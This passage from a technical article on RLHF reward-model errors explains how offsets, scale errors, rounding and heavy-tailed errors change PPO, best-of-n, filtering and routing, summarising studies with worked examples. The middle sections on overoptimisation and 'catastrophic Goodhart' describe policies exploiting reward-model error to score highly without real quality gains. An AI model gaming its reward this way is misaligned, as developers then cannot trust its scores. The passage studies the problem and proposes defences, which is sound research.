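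This unevenness lowers the true score achieved at a given average KL divergence. At β = 1, the two policies have an average divergence of 0.37 and an average true score of 1.59. Training with an accurate reward model and β of about 0.81 would give the same average divergence but an average true score of 1.67. The policy with doubled gaps has already moved so far that moving further gains little, whereas the policy with halved gaps has hardly moved and would gain a lot from moving further. Holding the KL divergence at a target does not help, because the target applies to the average over prompts.

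On prompts where annotators choose inconsistently, a compressed reward gap between responses keeps the policy close to the reference policy. A developer may welcome this if the inconsistency reflects real disagreement about what is good. But if the responses are merely hard to judge, as when the prompt asks for a long mathematical proof, the policy learns less than it does from easier prompts, even though the difference between a good and a bad response may matter more.

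### How offsets disturb the updates

Policy-gradient methods don't compute the optimum directly. They sample a response y, score it and change the policy's parameters in the direction

r(x,y) · ∇ log π(y|x),

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the parameters. An offset adds b(x) · ∇ log π(y|x) to this update. Averaged over the policy's responses, the addition is b(x) times the gradient of the sum of all probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero, and the offset has no effect on the average update.

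An offset does make individual updates noisier. Suppose the policy in the example has one adjustable number, a logit, for each response and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising. At the first step the KL penalty contributes nothing, because the policy still equals the reference policy. The estimated gradient for C's logit is then two thirds of the score if the sampled response is C, and minus one third of the score otherwise. Its average is 1/3 for both the true scores (0, 1 and 2) and the shifted scores (5, 6 and 7). But its standard deviation is 0.72 for the true scores and 3.07 for the shifted ones, so a developer using the shifted scores would need about 18 times as many samples to get an equally precise estimate.

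Subtracting a baseline, here the prompt's mean score, before each update removes the difference. Both sets of scores become −1, 0 and 1, and the standard deviation falls to 0.27, below that of the true scores without subtraction.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the default algorithm for RLHF, uses a learned baseline. It trains a second network, the value function V, to predict the score, and updates the policy using the advantage, which for a response of one token is

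r(x,y) − V(x).

Wu and colleagues prove that PPO's updates are not invariant to prompt-level offsets. If two runs start with the same value function V but one run's rewards are higher by b(x), its advantages are also higher by b(x). The runs therefore make different updates, even though both rewards express the same preferences. The advantages agree again once V in the run with the offset has risen by b(x). A network can probably learn a constant offset quickly, but one that varies irregularly between prompts should take longer, especially if each prompt appears only once or twice in training.

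For longer responses, PPO spreads the final score back over earlier tokens. The offset then adds

(λγ)^k · b(x)

to the advantage of a token with k more tokens to come, where γ discounts later rewards and λ controls how far back the score reaches. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, gives defaults of γ = 1 and λ = 0.95. With these values and an untrained V, an offset of 5 adds 5 to the last token's advantage but only about 0.4 to that of a token fifty places earlier. The offset thus gives tokens near the end of a response an extra push that has nothing to do with their quality.

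PPO also limits how far a token's probability can move in one round of updates. The limit applies to increases when the advantage is positive and to decreases when it is negative. An offset that changes the sign of an advantage therefore changes which limit applies, and the offset's effect no longer averages out.

Wu and colleagues' own algorithm, pairwise proximal policy optimisation (P3O), avoids the problem by using a baseline made from the policy's own responses. They start with the exact gradient, written as a sum over all responses, and subtract the policy's average score:

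Σ_y ( r(y) − Σ_y′ π(y′) r(y′) ) ∇π(y) = Σ_y Σ_y′ ( r(y) − r(y′) ) π(y′) ∇π(y).

The right-hand side contains only differences between scores for the same prompt, so any prompt-level offset cancels in every sampled pair, whatever the number of samples. *PS-PPO* (2026) states that RLHF methods without a value function typically make a similar choice, using the mean reward of several responses to the same prompt as the baseline.

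On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred P3O's responses to PPO's in 57 per cent of comparisons. This is only weak evidence about offsets, because P3O also drops the value function and treats a whole response as one action. The experiments compare complete algorithms and do not test the same reward with and without an added offset.

### How compressed gaps slow learning

A baseline does nothing about scale. Multiplying the scores by a changes the training objective to

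a · (average score) − β · KL = a · ( average score − (β/a) · KL ).

A global scale error that multiplies rewards by a changes the effective KL coefficient and also multiplies every plain gradient step by a. Halving the scores makes training half as fast at the start, but a larger learning rate can make up for this. Compression that varies across prompts is harder to compensate for, because a learning rate that suits the prompts with compressed scores may be too large for the rest.

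*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect through reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores over a policy's responses to one prompt. Offsets don't change the reward variance, but multiplying the scores by *a* multiplies it by *a*². For the uniform policy in the example, it is 0.67 with the true scores and 0.17 with the halved ones.

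They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

(average reward variance of the initial policy)^(−1/3).

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, for instance, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the learned one, however accurately the reward model ranks responses. Training is slow because the gradient almost vanishes when the likely responses all have nearly the same score. The gradient also changes very slowly, so the policy cannot quickly reach a region where learning is faster. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, which real training only approximates.

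Their experiments tested the prediction with sampled gradients. ArmoRM again stood in for human judgement and supplied the true reward. Razin and colleagues trained five new reward models on preferences that ArmoRM had labelled, varying the share of prompts whose response pairs came from the policy they were going to train. They also made a compressed version of ArmoRM that kept its rankings but separated responses less. They put all the rewards on a common scale, so that the variance would measure how well a reward separates responses and not merely its unit. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia language model with each reward, repeating each run three times. Four of the seven rewards show the pattern:

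| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on no pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward ranked every pair correctly, yet it raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than ArmoRM itself. After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of rewards, one of them designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative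 correlation for accuracy may not hold in general.

High variance alone does not ensure a large gain in true reward. In a further experiment with four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was too inaccurate for this gain to carry over to the true reward. Long training also reduced the advantage of high-variance rewards. With the learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, and the more accurate models generally reached a given true reward with less KL divergence. Compression therefore does the most harm when training is short.

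The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may separate the responses of one language model well and give nearly equal scores to those of another, so training with it can be fast for the first and slow for the second.

### Where a global offset stops being harmless

A global offset cancels only if every response to a prompt receives it exactly once. Common training choices break this condition.

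One such choice is a fixed score for unfinished responses. Developers usually cap the length of a response, and a response that reaches the cap lacks the token that marks its end. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, replace the score of such a response with −1. In an example they print, the reward model's output is 0.65 at the end of a finished summary, so −1 is a penalty compared with finishing. The outputs at earlier tokens, which are the scores the same summary would have received if it had stopped there, are mostly between −4 and −7.

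Suppose another reward model has a global offset of −5, so that finished responses that would have scored about 0 score about −5. The fixed score of −1 for unfinished responses is then four points higher than the score of a typical finished response. If the reference policy leaves 5 per cent of its responses unfinished and β = 1, the optimal policy without the offset leaves 1.9 per cent unfinished. With the offset, the odds of an unfinished response are exp(4), or about 55, times those under the reference policy, and the share rises to 74 per cent. At β = 0.05, a common setting, the factor is exp(80) and the optimal policy would almost never finish a response.

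A more extreme fixed score tolerates larger errors. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* sets the reward of unfinished responses to a large negative number such as −10, which would still be a penalty of five points in this case. The current Hugging Face implementation instead subtracts a fixed amount from the unfinished response's score. The offset then affects finished and unfinished responses equally, so it cancels. The penalty still depends on scale. If the scores are stretched by a factor of four, a deduction of 1 equals only a quarter of a point on the original scale.

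Another approach is to use no penalty. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) takes its reward from a frozen value network and scores unfinished responses like any others, with an offset fitted to length so that short and long responses with the same outcome score alike. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, about half of the responses in each batch were unfinished, yet the trained policy averaged 47.6 per cent on validation problems, compared with 46.6 per cent for PPO trained on correctness labels under the same cap. The method needs partial responses long enough to judge. Given a successful and an unsuccessful attempt at the same problem, the network ranked them correctly 84 per cent of the time from 4,096 tokens onwards, but only 60 per cent after 1,024 tokens (chance is 50 per cent).

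Clipping causes a similar problem because it can turn a global offset into a scale error that varies with the response. Suppose a developer limits scores to the range from −3 to 3. The true scores 0, 1 and 2 pass through unchanged. With an offset of 2 they become 2, 3 and 4, which clip to 2, 3 and 3. B and C now have the same score, and at β = 1 the policy's average true score falls from 1.58 to 1.27. With an offset of 5, all three scores clip to 3 and provide no training signal.

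Offsets also matter when rewards arrive at every step of a task and the number of steps can vary. An offset of 0.1 per step adds 1 point to an episode of 10 steps and 3 points to one of 30. At β = 1, this multiplies the odds of the longer episode over the shorter by exp(2), or about 7.4. A negative offset favours short episodes in the same way. The offset cancels only if all episodes have the same length.

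RLHF usually avoids this length dependence by giving the whole score at the last token, but discounting can reintroduce it. With γ = 0.99, an offset of 5 at the last token adds about 3 points to the return at the start of a 50-token response and 0.7 points at the start of a 200-token response, so a positive offset favours shorter responses. With γ = 1, the offset adds 5 points in both cases.

### Heavy-tailed errors

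The formula for the optimal policy requires Z(x), the sum of the weights, to be finite. This can fail if the reward error has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but not rare enough. Formally, a random quantity X is heavy-tailed if

e^(tu) · P(X > u) → ∞ as u → ∞, for every t > 0,

so that the probability of exceeding u falls more slowly than any exponential. The average of exp(X/β) is then infinite for every β. There is no optimal policy of the usual form, and no effective KL coefficient can describe the effect of the error.

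Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty gives no protection when the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. For any chosen reward level and KL limit, some policy has an average reward above that level and a KL divergence below that limit. They construct such a policy by raising the probability that the reward exceeds t to c/t, for a constant c, and then letting t grow.

Suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³ under the reference policy and c/t under the new policy, with c = 10. At t = 1,000, the new policy gets a reward above 1,000 one per cent of the time, which raises the average reward by about 15 at a KL divergence of 0.15. At t = 1,000,000, the average rises by the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.0003. If the probability under the reference policy were e^(−t) instead, the new policy with t = 1,000 would raise the average reward by about 10 at a divergence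 of about 10, and a larger t would not reduce the divergence needed for that gain.

If the error is heavy-tailed and true quality is not, a policy with a huge reward and a tiny KL divergence from the reference policy has almost the same average quality as the reference policy, so its reward consists almost entirely of error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They also prove that if the error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality grows without bound as β approaches zero.

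Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice. Starling 7B-alpha's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. On random text, its scores were ambiguous, while the other model's looked light-tailed. They then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, which is far from catastrophic Goodhart. However, the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that error and quality are independent in real reward models, so light tails alone do not guarantee good results.

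Bounding the reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but it can be harmful if the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent trained on clipped profits, which would be penalised no more for a huge loss than for a loss at the clipping limit.

Another option is to change the penalty. The post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* proposes capping the odds ratio between the new policy and the reference policy for every action. With a cap of 10, an action's probability can rise from one in a billion to only about ten in a billion, however large its reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence of order above 1, another measure of distance between policies. The optimal policy then weights responses by a power of their reward instead of an exponential.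 For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the paper proves that a fixed limit on this divergence also limits how far the average learned reward can rise.

That theorem guarantees that the learned reward won't explode, but it doesn't make the reward more accurate. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the same criticism of KL penalties, which it calls "a last-resort hedge", and argues for correcting the reward itself. The theory of KL-regularised learning with a wrong reward is also incomplete. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) bounds the resulting loss, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy-tailed errors to future work.

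## What each error does to best-of-n and to selection across prompts

Best-of-n sampling uses scores only to find the highest-scoring draft for one prompt, so most offset and scale errors don't change which draft it selects. A developer who filters a dataset or sets a pass mark compares scores from different prompts, so offsets that make no difference to best-of-n can determine which responses pass.

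### Which errors change the chosen draft

Suppose a reward model reports a(x)·r(x,y) + b(x), where a(x) is positive. For two drafts y₁ and y₂ of an answer to the same prompt, the reported scores differ by

a(x) · (r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

which has the same sign as the true difference. The draft with the highest true score therefore also has the highest reported score. This covers four of the six cases: offsets and scale errors that are either global or prompt-level. Any other strictly increasing transformation of the true reward is harmless too, as Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues note in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (2026).

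Errors that change the order of responses can change which one best-of-n returns. In the example with equally likely responses A, B and C (true scores 0, 1 and 2), the probability that none of four drafts is C is (2/3)⁴, or 0.20. Best-of-4 therefore returns C 80 per cent of the time, B 19 per cent and A 1 per cent, for an average true score of 1.79. Adding 5 to every score or doubling them all changes none of these figures. Adding 1.5 to B's score alone ranks B above C, so best-of-4 returns B 80 per cent of the time and the average true score falls to 1.17.

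In best-of-4, the size of the bonus matters only if it changes the order. A bonus of 0.9 leaves B just below C and does no harm, while all bonuses above 1 are equally harmful. In KL-regularised training with β = 1, the harm grows gradually with the bonus. The optimal policy's average true score falls from 1.58 without a bonus to 1.42 with a bonus of 0.9, 1.31 with 1.5 and 1.02 with 5.

### Raising n and lowering β

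A developer who wants to optimise harder against the same reward model can raise n or lower β. These are the average true scores for best-of-n in the example:

| Drafts (n) | True scores | 1.5 added to B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| 8 | 1.96 | 1.04 |
| 16 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

With the bonus, more drafts help at first and then hurt, because a large batch almost always contains a B. Lowering β eventually leads to B as well, but the average true score first rises to 1.31, compared with 1.22 for best-of-n. The probabilities in the exponential formula depend on how close the scores are. At β = 1, C keeps 36 per cent of the probability because it scores only half a point less than B, whereas best-of-16 almost never returns C.

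The scale of the scores affects how far KL-regularised training moves from the reference policy, but not how far best-of-n does. The KL divergence between best-of-n and the reference policy is

log n − (n − 1)/n

when no two drafts tie, and no larger when some do. It is 0.64 for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, whatever the scale of the scores. Best-of-n also cannot make any response more than n times as likely as before. If the language model gives a certain response once in a million drafts, best-of-4 returns it at most four times in a million, even if an error gives it an enormous score. Heavy-tailed errors, which can defeat a KL penalty, therefore do limited damage when n is small.

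Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements of this rise and fall. They trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to imitate a larger one, which stood in for human judgement. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the larger model's score followed

d · (p − q · d) for best-of-n, and d · (p − q · log d) for reinforcement learning,

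with separate constants p and q for each method. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Under reinforcement learning, the true score rose and later fell at much larger KL divergences than under best-of-n, so equal divergences do not mean equal optimisation pressure. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal learned scores, the true-score curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. Most of their training runs had no KL penalty, and adding one worked much like stopping the run early.

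Newer theory identifies which errors cause the decline. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure a reward model's error by ε, the share of pairs of typical responses that it puts in the wrong order. Offsets and positive scale factors shared by all responses to a prompt add nothing to ε. They measure performance by win rate, the chance that the chosen response beats a fresh one from the reference policy. Compared with any better policy one might aim for, best-of-n falls short by at most a constant times

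n · ε · log(1/ε) + (a coverage term).

The coverage term is large if the better policy relies on responses that the reference policy rarely gives, and it shrinks as n grows. The first term grows with n, so an intermediate n is best.

Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that picks at random from the top 1/M of the drafts. The error term in its bound is M · ε, which does not depend on the number of drafts. In the example, picking from the top two thirds of a large batch returns B and C equally often, for an average true score of 1.5 with or without the bonus. That is higher than best-of-n achieves with the bonus for any n, but well below the 2.00 that best-of-16 achieves with accurate scores.

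More drafts can also do harm when the scores of wrong answers are more spread out than those of right answers, which is a scale error that depends on the response. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Suppose right answers have normally distributed scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy rises at first and then falls towards zero. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at roughly

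n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

An offset or scale factor shared by all the answers cancels in this formula. But n* is extremely sensitive to the difference in spread between the scores of right and wrong answers. If right answers score 1 point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1, n* is about 7 when wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, and about 270,000 when wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.2. Yano and colleagues propose estimating n* without labels and stopping sampling there. They fit two normal distributions to the scores and assume that the one with the higher mean belongs to the right answers. Small errors in the fitted spreads could greatly change the stopping point.

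Another way to soften the choice is soft best-of-n, which picks draft i with probability proportional to exp(r_i/T), where T is a temperature. As the number of drafts grows, this method approaches the KL-regularised optimum with β = T. Prompt-level offsets still cancel, but scale matters again, since doubling the scores has the same effect as halving T. Aminian and colleagues tested the method after replacing each score with its rank among 256 responses to the same prompt. This removes prompt-level offsets and scale errors, so a given temperature means the same for every prompt. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n chose more harmful responses when n was large, and soft best-of-n reduced this effect.

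### When compressed gaps become ties

Compression leaves the choice of draft unchanged only if the scores are precise enough to keep the responses apart. If they are rounded, small gaps become ties, and best-of-n has to choose among the tied drafts at random. Here is the example again with scores rounded to whole numbers:

| Distortion | Before rounding | After rounding | Average true score, best-of-4 |
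|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 1.79 |
| Gaps × 0.7 | 0, 0.7, 1.4 | 0, 1, 1 | 1.48 |
| Gaps × 0.4 | 0, 0.4, 0.8 | 0, 0, 1 | 1.70 |
| Gaps × 0.4, then 0.3 added | 0.3, 0.7, 1.1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1.48 |
| Gaps × 0.2 | 0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |

The result depends on which responses round to the same whole number, so stronger compression is not always worse. Rounding also makes offsets matter, because an offset can change which responses tie. Adding 0.3 to all three compressed scores makes B tie with C instead of with A.

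Ordinary reward models can produce ties even though they output decimals. Many run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the largest value below 1 is about 0.996. If a reward model passes raw scores of 7 and 9 through the logistic function and stores the results in this format, both round to 1. Ties are far more common when the reward comes from a language model judge that grades in whole numbers.

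### An audit of a language-model judge

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested such a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 graded four responses to each prompt from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these grades with the dataset's reference scores. Across all prompts and responses, the correlation was 0.47, which many developers would consider acceptable. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores lowered the correlation to 0.27.

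Choosing the response the judge graded highest achieved 21.0 per cent of the possible gain, which is the difference in reference score between always picking the best response and picking at random. The judge's choice was the best response for 31.6 per cent of prompts, compared with 25 per cent expected from random choice.

The overall correlation was higher partly because the judge and the reference agreed on which prompts had better responses in general. That agreement doesn't help in choosing among four responses to one prompt. The choice of test responses can inflate the figures further. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, the correlation rose to 0.82 and the captured gain to 67.2 per cent, although the judge was no better at separating the original four.

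Compression and rounding made it harder to choose the best response to a prompt. For each point a response scored above its prompt's average in the reference scores, the judge graded it only 0.18 points above the prompt's average grade, on the same scale. Noise in the reference scores may account for part of this. The judge also used only about 20 different grades, and 67 per cent of pairs of responses to the same prompt tied.

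To see whether the ties hid real knowledge, Landesberg ran a separate test on 7,000 pairs. The same judge either graded the two responses separately or saw both and chose between them:

| Method | Pairs tied | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|
| Separate grades | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

When the separate grades tied but the reference ranked one response higher, direct comparison nearly always picked a response, and its pick was correct 78.5 per cent of the time. Both methods benefited from 500 easy pairs, each with a deliberately bad response.

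Another of Landesberg's experiments suggests that finer grades alone would not fix the problem, although he attributes much of it to the coarse grades. On 500 prompts, averaging five separate grades for each response reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99 to 29 per cent but raised accuracy only from 48.4 to 51.4 per cent. Much of the advantage of direct comparison may therefore come from showing the judge both responses at once.

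Direct comparison did worse than separate grading in a stricter best-of-4 test, in which the judge compared all six pairs of responses to each prompt. GPT-4.1-mini captured 12.3 per cent of the possible gain with comparisons and 26.2 per cent with separate grades. GPT-5 captured 68.6 per cent with comparisons and 79.8 per cent with separate grades. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, but they justify testing pairwise judging at the intended n.

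Recalibrating the grades does not help either. Landesberg fitted increasing functions that mapped the grades of five judges to the reference scores. This raised the overall correlation by about 23 per cent on average but left the captured gain almost unchanged. An increasing function cannot reorder responses or separate two that have the same grade.

### Decisions that compare prompts

Prompt-level offsets matter when responses to different prompts compete. Suppose a second prompt has responses D, E and F with true scores 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and a developer wants to keep the best three of the six responses as training data. With true scores, the developer keeps B, C and D, which average 1.5. If the reward model adds 3 to every score on the second prompt, the developer instead keeps D, E and F, whose true scores average 0.5, below the 0.75 expected from a random selection.

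Subtracting each prompt's mean score gives both prompts the scores 1, 0 and −1. The developer then keeps C, D and either B or E, for an average of 1.42. This corrects nearly all of the loss caused by the offset, but the result is slightly worse than with the true scores, because subtracting the means also removes the real half-point difference between the prompts.

A fixed threshold is even more fragile, because even a global offset or scale error can change which responses pass. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold that kept 30 per cent of the responses in one half of the HelpSteer validation set. It kept between 26 and 35 per cent of the other half, but for five of six reward models it kept between 46 and 60 per cent of the responses in HelpSteer2. The responses in the two datasets came from different sources, so part of the change may reflect a real difference in quality, but a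 developer cannot tell how much without new labels.

The same problem affects developers who save computation by drawing drafts one at a time until one scores above a threshold. Suppose the threshold in the example is 1.5 and the limit is four drafts. With true scores, this method matches the quality of best-of-4 but uses an average of only 2.4 drafts. If the reward model adds 5 to every score, the first draft always passes, and the average true score drops from 1.79 to 1. If it subtracts 5, no draft passes and every prompt uses all four drafts. The stopping rule of Yano and colleagues avoids this problem because it depends only on how the scores for one prompt are distributed.

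Routing means choosing which language model should answer a prompt, and whether offsets matter depends on how the router works. A common design tries a cheaper model first and passes the prompt to a stronger one if the answer scores below a threshold. As with any threshold, an offset can change which answers fall below it. The router in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts each model's average score on the prompt and chooses the model with the highest prediction. The prompt's offset cancels because all the predictions are for the same prompt.

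To account for cost, the router subtracts λ times each model's cost from its predicted score. Doubling all the scores has the same effect on the router's choices as halving λ, so a developer who adjusts λ to meet a fixed budget automatically corrects for a global scale error. If the scale varies by prompt, though, the router spends too much on prompts where the score gaps between models are stretched and too little where they are compressed.

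Some developers send a prompt to a better judge when the margin between the two highest scores is small. Prompt-level offsets cancel in this margin too, but compression makes every choice look close. In Landesberg's data the top two grades nearly always tied, so the margin was almost useless. With a budget for checking a quarter of the prompts, choosing those with the smallest margins achieved 5 per cent of the improvement available over random checking. Asking the judge for confidence intervals and checking the prompts with the widest ones achieved 26 per cent.

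This table shows which errors can change the result of each use, assuming no rounding:

| Use | Global offset | Prompt-level offset | Global scale error | Prompt-level scale error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | No | No | No | No |
| Soft best-of-n | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the top fraction across prompts | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Accept above a fixed threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
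| Route to the model with the highest predicted score | No | No | No | No |
| Route by predicted score minus cost | No | No | Yes | Yes |

### How much prompt means are worth

The usual benchmarks for reward models compare responses to the same prompt, so they cannot detect prompt-level offsets or show whether a model selects well across prompts, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out. Their Poolwise protocol tests this selection directly by keeping a fixed share of responses, usually the top-scoring 30 per cent, and measuring their average quality with separate labels.

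In one experiment they trained small reward models on HelpSteer ratings, with a loss that separates errors in the gaps between responses from errors in each prompt's mean. One group of models learned the correct prompt means. A second learned means that had been shuffled between prompts, and a third had no target for the mean at all. Each result below is an average over five training runs, tested on 1,123 new prompts with ratings from 0 to 4:

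| Model size | Target for the prompt mean | Average rating of selected responses | Accuracy within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion | Shuffled | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion | None | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion | Shuffled | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion | None | 3.202 | 74.2% |

Random selection would have given an average rating of 2.85. At both sizes, the models trained without a target for the mean were the most accurate at comparing responses to the same prompt, but they selected worse responses than the models trained on correct means. A developer who used pairwise accuracy to choose a model for filtering would therefore have chosen a worse one.

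A similar experiment, again with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, used HelpSteer2 preference pairs, whose ratings differ very little between prompts. Training on correct means raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.18 compared with Bradley-Terry training. When the model chose the best of four responses to each prompt, the difference was only 0.016, too small to distinguish from zero.

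Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested removing the prompt means from existing reward models' scores. For each of 378 HelpSteer prompts, they generated twelve extra responses and subtracted the mean score of those twelve from the scores of the original responses. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but for all six main reward models the average rating of the selected responses fell by between 0.07 and 0.33 points, from starting values between 3.20 and 3.33. Random selection would have given 2.83.

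The loss came entirely from a change in which prompts supplied the selected responses. Centring replaced between 23 and 50 per cent of the selection. For the reward model with the largest loss, it replaced half. The responses removed had an average rating of 3.31 and those added had an average of 2.65, so the average for the whole selection fell by half the difference, or 0.33.

Centring also lowered the average rating that two language-model judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, gave the selected responses. On a test of instruction following, it lowered the selected responses' pass rate by 6 to 11 percentage points. The results on a summarisation dataset were weaker, with a clear loss for four of the six reward models and a negligible gain for one.

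A training set with a higher average rating is not necessarily better. Raw scores favour prompts on which most responses are good, and many of those prompts may be easy, so a developer who wants examples of hard problems may prefer centred scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained language models on data filtered each way and found no difference between the resulting models. But neither was clearly better than the starting model, so this test could hardly have shown which filter was better.

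### Why an undetermined shift can still be informative

The mean score for each prompt is useful even in reward models trained only on comparisons, which do not directly constrain those means. All prompts share the network's weights, so comparisons on one prompt also affect the scores on others.

Suppose a reward model learns from comparisons to subtract 1 point for each factual error. If every response to one prompt contains two errors and every response to another contains none, the first prompt's mean reward will be 2 points lower, other things being equal. This difference reflects quality, even though no annotator compared the two prompts. Comparisons leave a feature's weight undetermined only if the feature never differs between responses to the same prompt. The prompt's topic is one such feature, so if the network gives poetry prompts an extra point, comparisons within a prompt won't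 correct it.

In practice, a prompt's mean score can be partly predicted from the prompt alone. Hasanaliyev and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from each of five language models and scored them with reward models trained on comparisons. For one of these reward models, a linear predictor given only the prompt explained between 46 and 59 per cent of the variation in mean scores on new prompts. They offer two speculative explanations. Training data usually contain many prompts with few responses each, which may push a network towards a single scale for all prompts. Some responses, such as refusals, may also get low scores whatever the prompt, which would give different prompts a common reference point.

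Means can be predictable without being meaningful, since an extra point for every poetry prompt would be easy to predict too. The comparison with human ratings in Poolwise is stronger evidence that they are meaningful. On HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's mean score and its mean human rating was between 0.40 and 0.58 for the six main reward models. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The useful part of the mean therefore seems to depend on how well the responses answer their own prompt, not just on how they read in isolation.

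Another part of the mean is probably error. On HelpSteer2, all 17 reward models tested gave lower average scores to responses to longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings showed no clear difference. A filter that uses raw scores would keep too few responses to long prompts, though the same scores could still be good for choosing among drafts for the same prompt.

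## How to tell which error a reward model has

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response people preferred. This depends only on which score is higher, so a prompt's offset or a positive scale factor cannot affect it. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on soft targets, labels that set the preferred response's probability at a value such as 95 per cent instead of 100. Across five training losses and three ways of assigning the targets, the average score gap shrank to between 78 and 93 per cent of its size under ordinary labels, while accuracy stayed within one percentage point.

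A single correlation between scores and human ratings doesn't identify the error either. In the earlier example, the true scores are 0, 1 and 2 for responses A, B and C to the first prompt, and 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 for responses D, E and F to the second. Adding 3 to every score on the second prompt lowers the correlation across all six responses from 1 to 0.28, but best-of-n still returns the best response to each prompt. If 5.9 is added to B's score instead, the correlation across A, B and C is also 0.28, but best-of-n returns B instead of C.

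The following procedure separates the cases. The cheaper tests come first.

| Step | Data needed | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the variance | Several rated responses to each of a few hundred prompts | Prompt-level offsets |
| 2. Fit the calibration slope | New comparisons from a named group of annotators | Global scale errors |
| 3. Fit the slope by group | A few hundred comparisons per group | Prompt-level scale errors, saturation |
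| 4. Add features | The same comparisons, with each response's length and style measured | Response-dependent offsets |
| 5. Score anchors | Two responses of known quality for each prompt | Global and prompt-level offsets |
| 6. Scan β | Trusted quality ratings at several values of β | Errors that no β can repair |
| 7. Repeat after training | New comparisons of the trained policy's responses | Errors that grow under optimisation |

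### Step 1: split the variance

Write the score of response j to prompt i as an overall mean, plus an amount u_i shared by the prompt's responses, plus a remainder e_ij. The between-prompt variance share is

share = σ_u² / (σ_u² + σ_e²),

where σ_u² and σ_e² are the variances of the two parts. With n responses per prompt, the usual estimate (the intraclass correlation) is

(M_B − M_W) / (M_B + (n − 1) · M_W).

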